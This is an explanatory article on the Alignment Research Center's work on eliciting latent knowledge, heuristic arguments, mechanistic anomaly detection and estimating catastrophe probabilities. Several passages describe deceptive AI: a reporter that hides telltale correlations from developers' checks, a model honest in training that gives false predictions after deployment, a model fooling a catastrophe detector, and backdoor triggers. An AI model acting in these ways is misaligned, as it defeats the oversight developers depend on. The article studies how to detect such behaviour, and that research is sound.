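The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The direct translator D and the human simulator H have the same question-answering loss, so D has the lower total only if R(D) < R(H). The breaker therefore needs a world in which R(D) > R(H).

If R measures complexity, D seems to have the advantage because it has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept, whereas H has to contain the entire human model of the world. But the size of H depends only on the human model, while D can become more complicated as the predictor grows.

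Christiano and colleagues worked through this for the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of live and dead cells that change according to fixed rules. In their version, people see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and infer from the changing counts that objects are moving. The predictor tracks every cell. To locate an object, the direct translator needs a copy of the pattern of cells that makes it up, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The human simulator needs only a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, penalising complexity selects the human simulator.

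**Penalising computation time** is harder for the breaker to defeat. The human simulator has to reason through a model of the world to answer a single question, while the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the answer depends on a large share of them, reading off the answer also takes a lot of computation. But some problems are very hard to reason about even in a small model, so the breaker also has to assume that such problems never appear in the human simulator's training. Decrypting a coded message is one such problem, but both reporters might fail at it, in which case it would favour neither. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a cleverly chosen set of questions for which answering truthfully takes the least computation.

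One variation on this idea also counts the predictor's computation against the reporter. When a thief takes the diamond and leaves a clue that appears on camera much later, the predictor can infer the theft before it infers whether people will notice, so the direct translator can answer sooner. The breaker responds with a thief who rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will steal it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so, and in this case it would answer "safe" even if the thief went on to steal the diamond.

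Comparing answers across many situations looks more promising. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief, and some feature X of its actions, such as repeatedly accessing one place in memory, helps corrupt the camera. When X is present, the predictor gives tampering a 49% probability, but people give it only 1% because they don't understand what X does. The predictor therefore forecasts that the diamond will look safe in about 50% of these cases, while people would expect about 2%.

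The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault has defended the diamond, and treats these as independent. The human simulator starts from the predictor's forecast that the diamond will look safe half the time, then explains it as a person would. To a person, tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, so it gives each a probability of about 25%. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time, but the human simulator almost never reports both, because either one would explain the footage. Developers could look for suspicious correlations like this and penalise them.

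The breaker responds with a reporter that anticipates the check and adjusts its answers to hide the correlation. This reporter first has to find out where human expectations are wrong, which could mean running the enormous predictor many times and might take more computation than telling the truth. But a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal enough of the same errors with little computation. Christiano and colleagues called their argument against such checks "very far from watertight".

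In early 2022, ARC held a contest for outside proposals. It offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for methods that handled every counterexample ARC had already described, even if they did not solve ELK. ARC listed the features of a world in which all known methods would fail, including an enormous predictor with a very short description and tampering that no later action could reveal. Entrants could also argue that some of these features were impossible or inconsistent with each other. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000.

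These failures do not show that ELK is impossible. Christiano and colleagues first thought the hard part was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator, but several of their methods could do this in the simplest cases. They were no longer sure that ELK had one fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones.

### The questions ARC needs answered

ARC limited itself to what it called narrow elicitation, in which a wrong answer counts against a training method only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. A clear test is whether the reporter reveals that a thief has stolen the diamond and left a fake. If somebody replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years, ARC does not need the reporter to say whether it is still the same diamond.

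Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of what a model knows. They looked for signs of knowledge, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and thereby lowers the model's loss. In disputed cases they relied on human judgement. Because every method they examined failed in an obvious way, they thought they could leave the definition for later.

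ARC was mainly interested in why things look normal. Suppose someone replaces a chair in a room with an identical one. The reporter must not say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If Bob is asked to pick a random number and says seven because tiny machines have influenced his neurons, the reporter may call this chance, since people have no better explanation for why anyone picks seven. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts and makes him say that Paris is the capital of France, the reporter must not say that he answered from what he learned at school.

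None of these questions is about whether the AI is lying or what it is trying to do. People understand what it means for a camera to show what is in a room, and in easy cases they can check. They would find it much harder to say what counts as an honest answer about an AI's intentions, let alone label thousands of examples. Representing tampering also helps a vault predictor forecast footage, because tampering affects the footage, but the predictor does not obviously have to represent its own honesty to do this.

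Asking about honesty would not expose a human simulator either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical language model that says it is completely honest because it has calculated that its questioner is most likely to believe this answer. A human simulator's answer about the vault would be equally worthless, so choosing factual questions does not solve ELK, although it gives developers something they can train on and makes failures easier to recognise.

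Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. In their proposal, people choose which version of themselves, a day from now, they would trust with the next decision, so they don't have to judge the distant future themselves. For example, they will probably prefer a plan that leaves them fed to one that makes them miss a meal. The chosen version chooses a successor in the same way, and after many steps a much wiser version judges the original plan. The AI has to predict all of these choices, but at each step it only needs to answer ordinary questions about whether people are safe and are who they appear to be.

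This is much more speculative than the analysis of the vault. Someone might see a ten-second advert by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips, and decide five years later to spend their life making paperclips. Nothing in between would look wrong to a person asking narrow questions. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the AI could consider other adverts the person might just as easily have seen, and find that almost every other version of that person thought the paperclips were a bad idea. They acknowledged that getting reliable answers about such alternatives might be another unsolved problem.

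### Why ARC looks for the worst case

Christiano and colleagues feared that a method that worked for human-level AI might fail soon after AI passed that level, before anyone had time to develop another. A method that relies on people catching an AI's tricks could fail quickly, perhaps without clear warning, once the AI was better than people in the areas that mattered. They wanted methods that would work no matter how large models became or what they learned.

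ARC's researchers also thought the worst case might be easier to work on. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and researchers can use very simple examples because a worst-case method has to handle those too. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of serious failure. If the search failed, he expected it to turn up simple situations in which misalignment seemed unavoidable, which would also be useful to know.

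He expected, at best, convincing arguments for safety rather than a proof, followed by years in which people tried and failed to find a problem. After that, he expected practical work to need orders of magnitude more investment than the theory. He gave about even odds that no great theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments mattered, so he wanted theory and experiments to proceed at the same time.

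Many people told him that his task was impossible, since any algorithm must fail under some conditions. He replied that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He admitted that his optimism rested on intuition, that the problem was "incredibly imprecise", and that feasibility was one of his biggest concerns.

Others objected that real networks do not simulate physics or make deductions from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed, but expected capable models to do something similar in parts of their reasoning. He doubted that a method that failed for simple reasoning would succeed for complicated reasoning, and he had not seen a method that needed complexity to work. This is a good reason to study simple cases first, but a weaker reason to reject a method that fails only in a strange case, because real networks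 may share some regularity that the method could use and that the breaker's imaginary network lacks. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models".

One such regularity would be that networks store facts in a form that is easy to read. Researchers at EleutherAI tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* by training language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then used linear probes, which predict the right answer from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. Especially in the middle layers, these probes usually recovered the model's latent knowledge even when its output was false. If more capable models also store their knowledge in this form, developers may never encounter ARC's hardest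 cases. But the experiment can't show whether this will happen, because in those cases translating the network's knowledge is more complicated than the network itself.

Christiano and colleagues also described what they would do if handed a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. This requires only one reporter to notice each problem, provided nobody has trained any of them to raise alarms for their own sake. They thought this might work for a predictor like the vault's but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to do their own learning or planning.

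## ARC's position: heuristic arguments as explanations of a network

By the end of 2022, ARC had largely stopped looking for better ways to train a reporter. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a year spent almost entirely on one idea from the 2021 report, which was to examine the reasons behind a model's answers.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, so developers can't use those answers to determine which one they have. But developers could also examine what causes the predictor to forecast footage of a diamond on its pedestal. If nobody tampered with a camera in the training cases, the cause should be the predictor's own representation of a diamond that stays where it is. Developers who could explain the training forecasts this way could then check whether the same explanation covers a new forecast. If it didn't, they could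 reject the plan without asking a reporter anything.

This requires a definition of "explanation" precise enough for a computer to apply. Interpretability research usually aims at explanations that people can understand, but a large network may not work in a way that allows them. Formal verification aims at proof, which the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* considers too strict for large networks. A proof has to bound every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. ARC instead proposes making a best estimate that assumes there is no structure until somebody points some out.

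The explanation would be for an algorithm to use. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows it to be as large and as incomprehensible to a person as the network itself.

### Twin primes and the presumption of independence

The 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues introduces this kind of reasoning with an example from the mathematician Terence Tao. A twin prime pair is two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but a short argument estimates how many are below one million without counting them.

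A number near x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is extraordinarily hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime. The presumption of independence is the default of treating quantities as unrelated until an argument shows how they are related, and it allows one to multiply the two probabilities:

P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln x × 1/ln x = 1/ln² x

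Christiano and colleagues apply the probability for the largest number, N, to all the smaller ones. This gives N/ln² N, or about 5,240 pairs below one million. The figure is too low because small numbers are prime more often than large ones. Adding up 1/ln² x for each x instead gives about 6,250.

But the two events are related. If x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For x and x + 2 this happens only if x leaves a remainder of 2, which has probability 1/3, so the estimate has to be multiplied by 3/4. The factor for any odd prime p is

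(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The factors for all the primes, including the 2 for evenness, multiply to about 1.32.

| Method | Twin prime pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| Independence, with one probability for all numbers | about 5,240 |
| Independence, with a probability for each number | about 6,250 |
| The same, corrected for shared divisibility | about 8,250 |
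| Actual count | 8,169 |

The corrected estimate is about 1% too high. No proof rules out some further relationship between x and x + 2 that would change the estimate completely, and the argument's probabilities don't allow for this. The first calculation would also predict about 5,240 pairs of primes that differ by 1, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

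Some mistakes are harder to notice than that one. Christiano and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Fermat's equation a³ + b³ = c³ and estimate that it has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if the estimate were right. But every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a complicated formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Once someone notices the formula, the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0. An estimate that a network is safe could be wrong in the same way.

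### The heuristic estimator

Mathematicians can formalize proof with a verifier, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and either confirms that the proof works or gives no verdict. Christiano and colleagues wanted a similar program for heuristic arguments like these. Their heuristic estimator takes a quantity X and arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess for X, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It accepts several arguments because a later one can overturn an earlier one, and it must return a default guess even without any arguments.

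They asked for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is the constant itself.
- Estimates add up as averages do. With the same arguments throughout, Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y).
- The estimator respects proofs. If there is a proof that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- An irrelevant argument does not change the estimate.
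- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y).

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six. They proposed looking for one that works on Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. The easiest method works through the gates in order and treats the inputs to each gate as independent. In one of their examples, a circuit with three inputs outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is on. Each gate is on with probability 3/8, so the method gives 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the two gates share an input and usually agree.

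A better method also keeps track of some of the correlations. ARC's version, cumulant propagation, can then return impossible answers. Suppose five quantities each have a variance of 1, and the covariance between neighbours is 0.9. Nobody has calculated the other covariances, so the method sets them to 0. Its estimate for the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ is

5 − 2 × 4 × 0.9 = −2.2

A variance can't be negative. If y₁ closely follows y₂ and y₂ closely follows y₃, then y₁ and y₃ are probably related too, and 0.9² = 0.81 is a better guess for their covariance than 0. Estimating all the unknown covariances this way gives a variance of about 1. Christiano and colleagues could do this for simple patterns of known covariances, but did not know how to do it efficiently in general. They considered this the largest obstacle to a formal account of heuristic arguments like the one that exists for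 proof.

They did not require that more arguments make the estimate more accurate, though this property might seem essential. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the first estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so the valid proof has made the estimate less accurate. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead can often cause a much larger error. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues explored a further property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

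### What makes an argument an explanation

Christiano and colleagues wanted to know why a circuit behaves as it does, not only how often it outputs 1. Developers can estimate how often by running the circuit on random inputs and counting. A thousand 1s in a row would be more convincing than any heuristic argument, which might overlook a relationship in the circuit. But sampling works equally well on a circuit that someone has scrambled beyond recognition, so it doesn't require understanding the circuit.

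ARC distinguished deductive estimates, which are derived from the circuit's definition, from inductive ones, which rely on inferring from observed outputs that some unknown cause must be at work. ARC wanted its estimator to be deductive, whereas logical induction learns from experience which arguments to trust. ARC could not define the difference formally. Banning randomness would not rule out inductive estimates, since a program could still sample by running the circuit on a fixed list of inputs that merely look random.

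An explanation can also be valid but useless. Checking all 256 inputs of an eight-input circuit proves that it always outputs TRUE, but leaves 256 results that each seem to have come out right by luck. ARC's measure of quality, surprise accounting, adds two amounts, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first amount is the number of features of the circuit that the explanation has to specify. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would remain if everything else were random. In the Alignment Research Center's worked example, the top and bottom halves of the circuit use the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate joins them.

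| Explanation | Bits to explain | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half is also matched by an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half is the negation of the other, so one of them must always be TRUE. This explanation is a proof, but the measure does not require one.

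By this measure, a list of memorised facts counts as an explanation of a network if no other explanation has lower total surprise. ARC hoped to write explanations with adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to reduce their total surprise, much as developers already use it to reduce a network's loss. The method for adding up surprise is still informal, and many details are missing.

### Checking whether the usual reason applies

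Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging an input, even one that looks ordinary, when the model's output arises for a different reason than it did in training. In ARC's notation, f(x) is some property of the model's output, such as whether the forecast shows a safe diamond, and E[f] is its average over the training set. For a new input x*, the goal is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that produced such differences in training.

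Suppose a predictor for the vault models the world as atoms and light. In training, its forecasts show the same diamond from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, the forecast footage is unchanged, but the atoms have moved, so this explanation no longer applies. The explanation also fails if the thief rigs the camera, because the picture no longer comes from light reflecting off the diamond. According to the Alignment Research Center, even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly. A diamond normally keeps its shape because small disturbances cannot change it, but in this case a large disturbance happened to leave everything as it was.

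A real predictor would have many reasons for its forecasts, and some might involve tampering even in training. ARC therefore proposed that developers choose a small number ε that they are confident exceeds the share of training forecasts due to tampering. Any part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training behaviour could contain all the legitimate reasons, so developers would treat the new forecast as suspicious if even one such part failed to explain it.

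For example, suppose an explanation of the training forecasts has four parts, and ε is 0.1%. The developers cannot read the explanation, so they don't know what the parts mean.

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share in training | Flagged on a new input? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% | No |
| A locked door stops the thief | 2.94% | No |
| An unusual defence stops the thief | 0.05% | Yes |
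| The thief rigs the camera | 0.01% | Yes |

Without the last two reasons, the explanation still covers 99.94% of the training forecasts, so either of them could be tampering. Without the locked door, it covers only 97.06%, so the door must be legitimate. The rule catches the rigged camera but also rejects a defence that would have saved the diamond. This is a serious problem if people want an AI that can find defences nobody has thought of.

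ARC hoped that using several sensors would help. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of a camera. If the diamond is safe, whether because nobody came or because a new defence worked, both sensors look normal for that one reason. A thief who takes the diamond has to make both look normal in some other way. Developers could look for the earliest point at which the causes of the two readings meet, and accept any forecast in which both readings come from that point. Whether this works depends on the form the explanations take, which ARC had not settled.

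The Alignment Research Center thought MAD might also detect a model that was deceiving its developers. In one example, a model wants to produce as many paperclips as possible. It predicts videos accurately in training because it expects developers to replace it otherwise. After deployment, it deliberately gives a wrong prediction to help start a robot rebellion. Its predictions in training vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but the wrong prediction comes from a change in strategy. If a detector could distinguish these two mechanisms, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. This may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if developers can't properly judge the model's output on that case even after the detector flags it.

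ARC suggested easier versions of the problem that researchers could test immediately. In one, they train a small network to do an ordinary task but return large numbers whenever the input contains a secret trigger. The detector must then determine whether the trigger caused a particular large output. In another, two sensors on a Game of Life grid detect live cells, one exactly 200 steps after the other. In training, this always happens because a single moving pattern, called a glider, passes both sensors. The detector must identify cases where two separate gliders happen to produce the same readings.

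### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

The other main use for explanations is low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model will do something so rare that random testing would probably never reveal it. This does not require comparing the reasons behind individual outputs.

The Alignment Research Center starts from a simple scheme for making a model M safe. Developers build a catastrophe detector C that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They search for a distribution D of inputs that makes catastrophe as likely as possible, while training the model to make it less likely. At each step they need to know the chance of catastrophe, which is the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D. If a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, developers would need about that many samples to measure its frequency.

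An explanation could make this much cheaper. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and the structure of the model and the inputs shows that the conditions are independent. If each one holds once in a million inputs, the chance of all three is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Developers can get this figure from about three million samples, or fewer if they also understand why each condition holds.

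But the conditions may not be independent. If a single plan inside the model would bring about all three, the true chance could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. This is the same mistake as with consecutive primes, but here the relationship is much harder to notice. A low estimate is therefore reassuring only if the explanation includes whatever structure in the model could produce a catastrophe.

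The scheme also assumes that the detector identifies catastrophes correctly. ARC acknowledged that a model more intelligent than the detector could find ways to fool it, and treated this as a separate problem.

### The no-coincidence principle

Both uses work only if an explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a no-coincidence principle, which holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved it. If 11% of the digits were 3s, they would expect to find a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* took up Gowers's principle in 2025.

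Rare events will still happen by chance if one looks at enough cases. Hilton gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and should happen 1% of the time. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so about ten of them should occur by chance. The principle applies when such coincidences occur far more often than that.

ARC tried to turn the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards and different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The coincidence, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind. If the circuit behaves randomly, each has a probability of 1/2ⁿ of giving an output ending in n zeros, so the probability that none of them does is about

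(1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and by chance one would expect 1,024 of them to produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. The probability that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴. But a circuit that flips every bit obviously has property P, because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a program V which takes a circuit and a piece of advice and either accepts or rejects them. For every circuit with property P, some advice makes V accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. V's running time and the length of the advice must grow at most as a power of the circuit's size. The advice plays the part of a heuristic argument identifying the circuit's special structure.

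ARC's first attempt used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. It was a poor test of explanation because V could, without any advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. The conjecture also uses 99% rather than 100%, which lets V make mistakes on a small fraction of random circuits. With 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe.

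A trained network is also a coincidence in this sense, because its loss is far lower than that of a network with random parameters. ARC bases its belief that such networks have explanations on the general principle, and says it might change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false. Proving the conjecture would be of limited help, because ARC admits that it could be true for unsatisfying reasons: the advice that satisfies V may not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way. The conjecture also doesn't provide a way to find the advice.

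Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* raises a possible exception. A chess-playing network may value a queen more highly than a pawn because this worked in the games it played, and there might be no deeper reason for the exact values. ARC expected that its explanations would have to allow for such facts. But according to a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC now thinks that everything in a purely computational system can be explained, including exactly how much less likely a model is to win after it loses its queen. Only facts about data from outside the system would have to be learned by observation.

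### Matching random sampling

In 2025 ARC gave this work a more concrete target. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. It is easier to tell whether one method of estimation beats another.

The Alignment Research Center states the matching sampling principle (MSP), its conjecture about doing as well as random sampling at equal cost, for a network M with parameters θ that takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For a given context, let μ(c) be the network's true average output over all x, and let v(c) be the variance. For every network architecture there should be an estimator G such that, whatever the parameters, there is an explanation π no longer than roughly the list of parameters, and for every error tolerance ε:

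- G takes no longer than it would take to run the network about 1/ε² times.
- The average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² is at most ε² times the average over c of v(c).
- G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions come from sampling. If developers average k random outputs, their expected squared error is v/k, which is ε²v when k = 1/ε². The context keeps the explanation from just stating the answer, which it could do if there were only one average to estimate. With a great many contexts, a short explanation can't list every answer, so it has to describe something the answers have in common.

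The Alignment Research Center illustrates why this might be possible with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50% for how often it outputs 1, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that different gates share inputs. If the explanation includes this, the estimator can correct its figure without running the circuit. Another is that only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then identifies those 10 bits, and the estimator checks the combinations one by one. If it has time for only 512, it uses those results and assumes the rest are evenly split. This is only slightly more accurate than 512 random samples, which is why ARC aims just to match sampling in every case. ARC expects much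 larger gains for trained networks because they have so much structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the MSP is not yet a fully mathematical statement. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which ARC's Michael Winer gives his own view of the work in 2026, also applies the rule to parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator cannot treat them as correlated in general on that basis. The same applies to any more complicated object derived from the network.

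Winer's example is the Liouville function λ, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Suppose that, of 1,000 numbers checked, 520 have the value +1 and 480 have the value −1, so their values sum to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the two values are equally common and that each number's value is unrelated to the others, which gives an estimate of 0. It then corrects this estimate only for the numbers checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

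It can still choose those 1,000 numbers at random, since the rule concerns only what one infers from them. The low estimate also depends on the two presumptions, of which mathematicians have proved only the first. ARC claims that if the second were false, there would be a heuristic argument showing why, and the estimator could use it.

The MSP is only the claim that a good explanation exists. ARC therefore has a second version, "train and explain", in which one program trains the network and another builds the explanation alongside it in a similar amount of time. If the two take equally long, safety doubles the cost of training, which ARC considers a small increase. Winer also describes a weaker version, in which the estimator only has to match sampling on average over random networks of a given architecture. This is easier to study, but a trained network is not random, so researchers would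 still have to find out how training has made it different.

### The plan in 2026

Winer sets out how ARC hopes to use all this to align a powerful AI:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it enters the network.
2. Turn that structure into advice that improves a mechanistic estimator of the network's behaviour.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the network will receive, to estimate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophe.
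4. Train the network to make that estimate acceptably small.

Developers have to watch the training because the structure may be impossible to recover afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If something could be hidden this well in a network's parameters, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid this by recording each new piece of structure as it appears. Winer calls this part of the agenda half-baked because ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of it.

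The description of the inputs cannot be purely mechanistic, because developers have to count how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework and cannot work it out from first principles. Winer thinks this is acceptable because the network may have been optimised to fool developers, but the world has not been, unless somebody has poisoned the data. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width but an unknown centre, developers can estimate the centre from samples and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. This should be more accurate than running the network on the same samples and averaging the results. ARC has spent very little time on more realistic cases.

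Somebody also has to define mathematically which outcomes are good. Winer thinks this is the most neglected part of the agenda. The definition he finds most plausible resembles the chain of successors in the ELK report. The AI would keep its user safe, help them learn about the world, and leave hard questions to the person they later become. It would have to make the world better by that person's eventual judgement, without manipulating that judgement.

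MAD is now an optional part of the plan. In late 2022, ARC devoted about a third of its research to formalising heuristic arguments and another third to using them for MAD. Winer says MAD is now "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on why models achieve a low loss. He thinks MAD would solve deceptive alignment if it worked. But he also thinks nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

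In the vault example, if the estimator's advice includes every fact the network learns, it should include the fact about transistors that even the best-informed human didn't know in ARC's earlier counterexample. Winer expects the estimated probability of catastrophe to reflect dangerous plans that rely on such facts. But if the developers have defined a catastrophe as footage of an empty pedestal, a perfect estimator will correctly assign a lower probability of catastrophe when the camera is rigged. To avoid this, they would need either a definition that refers to the diamond itself or a working version of MAD.

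## Is eliciting latent knowledge the same problem as ontology identification?

Like the vault's owner, the builders of MIRI's diamond maximiser lack a definition that refers to the diamond itself rather than to evidence of it. The owner's evidence is forecast footage, and the builders' is pictures from a webcam. Neither can pick out the right part of the AI's model by hand, because the model may not divide the world up as people do.

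Christiano and colleagues at ARC expected a messier mismatch between human and AI concepts than the one in MIRI's usual examples, where people think in terms of solid objects and the AI represents atoms or something smaller. They found such cases useful as simple examples but not very likely. They also imagined an AI that makes long-term predictions from alien principles about memes and sociology, without representing what any individual believes. They worried most about a mismatch that couldn't be described as a difference in level of detail. Large language models already contained some computations that researchers could recognise and many that they couldn't.

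MIRI's visible thoughts project, from about the same time, tried to reduce the mismatch by encouraging developers to build AIs that think more like people. ARC wanted a method that would work even if AIs didn't think this way.

Christiano came to the problem through a machine learning proposal. He had feared that gradient descent would produce a capable agent with its own goals, and hoped developers could learn what such an agent would know without training it. One speculative method, imitative generalisation, searches for the change to people's own model of the world that would let them make the best predictions. But the best model might not contain "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues compared this to receiving the code for our universe from the aliens who simulate it. We could run the code and watch ourselves walking around, but we would still have to work out which parts were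 people. They thought the right match might be obvious once found, but they wanted a procedure that would recognise it in any model and did not have one.

### Two meanings of the term

ARC mostly used "ontology identification" more narrowly than MIRI did. Christiano and colleagues used it for the special case of ELK in which the trained model works by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so the main task is to find the correspondence. This definition does not mention goals. But in the appendix where they credited MIRI, they defined ontology identification as mapping between the two models to translate human goals into goals the AI can use, and said they meant roughly what earlier writers had meant.

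On ARC's narrower definition of ontology identification, ELK is the larger problem, because a predictor may contain not only a model of the world but also processes that themselves learn or pursue goals. ARC calls this learned optimisation. Christiano and colleagues could not sharply separate learned optimisation from ontology identification, and did not know whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

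On MIRI's definition, ELK covers only part of ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this when they discussed model splintering, the problem of carrying a reward function from one model to another. Work on model splintering assumes a partial translation that already handles the clear cases ARC cared about. They called model splintering, in some sense, the "other half" of ontology identification, and explicitly set it aside.

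This limits ARC's statement that ELK and Yudkowsky's problem are the same underneath. Yudkowsky's essay describes an AI that attends to the finger instead of what the finger is pointing at, and ARC recognised its own human simulator in that description. Yudkowsky concentrated on mistakes in the training data and on how the AI's model would include its overseer, while ARC concentrated on the danger that training would favour the human simulator because the human model is simple. Both asked how to get the AI to refer to the right thing in a clear case, which leaves open what it should do in an unclear one.

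### Would true answers supply a goal?

Suppose somebody solves ELK. Let z(a) be the predictor's internal state when it forecasts the results of plan a, and let r(z, q) be the reporter's answer to question q. Developers who wanted diamond could have a search procedure choose the plan

a* = argmaxₐ r(z(a), "How much diamond is there?")

The score now refers to diamond instead of footage, so the result looks like a diamond maximiser.

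Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is probably not the same problem as ontology identification. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked for honest answers only to "straightforward" questions, but a search for the highest-scoring plan will find plans that raise questions that aren't straightforward. Suppose the reporter is right about all but one plan in 100,000, and wildly exaggerates the amount of diamond in that one. It will almost certainly be right about a plan chosen at random, but a search through ten million plans for the most diamond will come across about 100 exaggerated ones and choose among those. A reporter could make such exaggerations even if it met ARC's requirements for ELK. For example, a plan might fill the galaxy with a material that people have no word for, and ARC did not require a reporter to say whether that counts as diamond.

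ARC intended to use the answers only to keep people safe while those people left harder questions to their later selves. Christiano and colleagues argued that unclear cases matter less here, because a future in which it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy has already gone wrong. The AI can reject such a future without deciding whether they are. A diamond maximiser, however, has to compare strange futures to find the best one.

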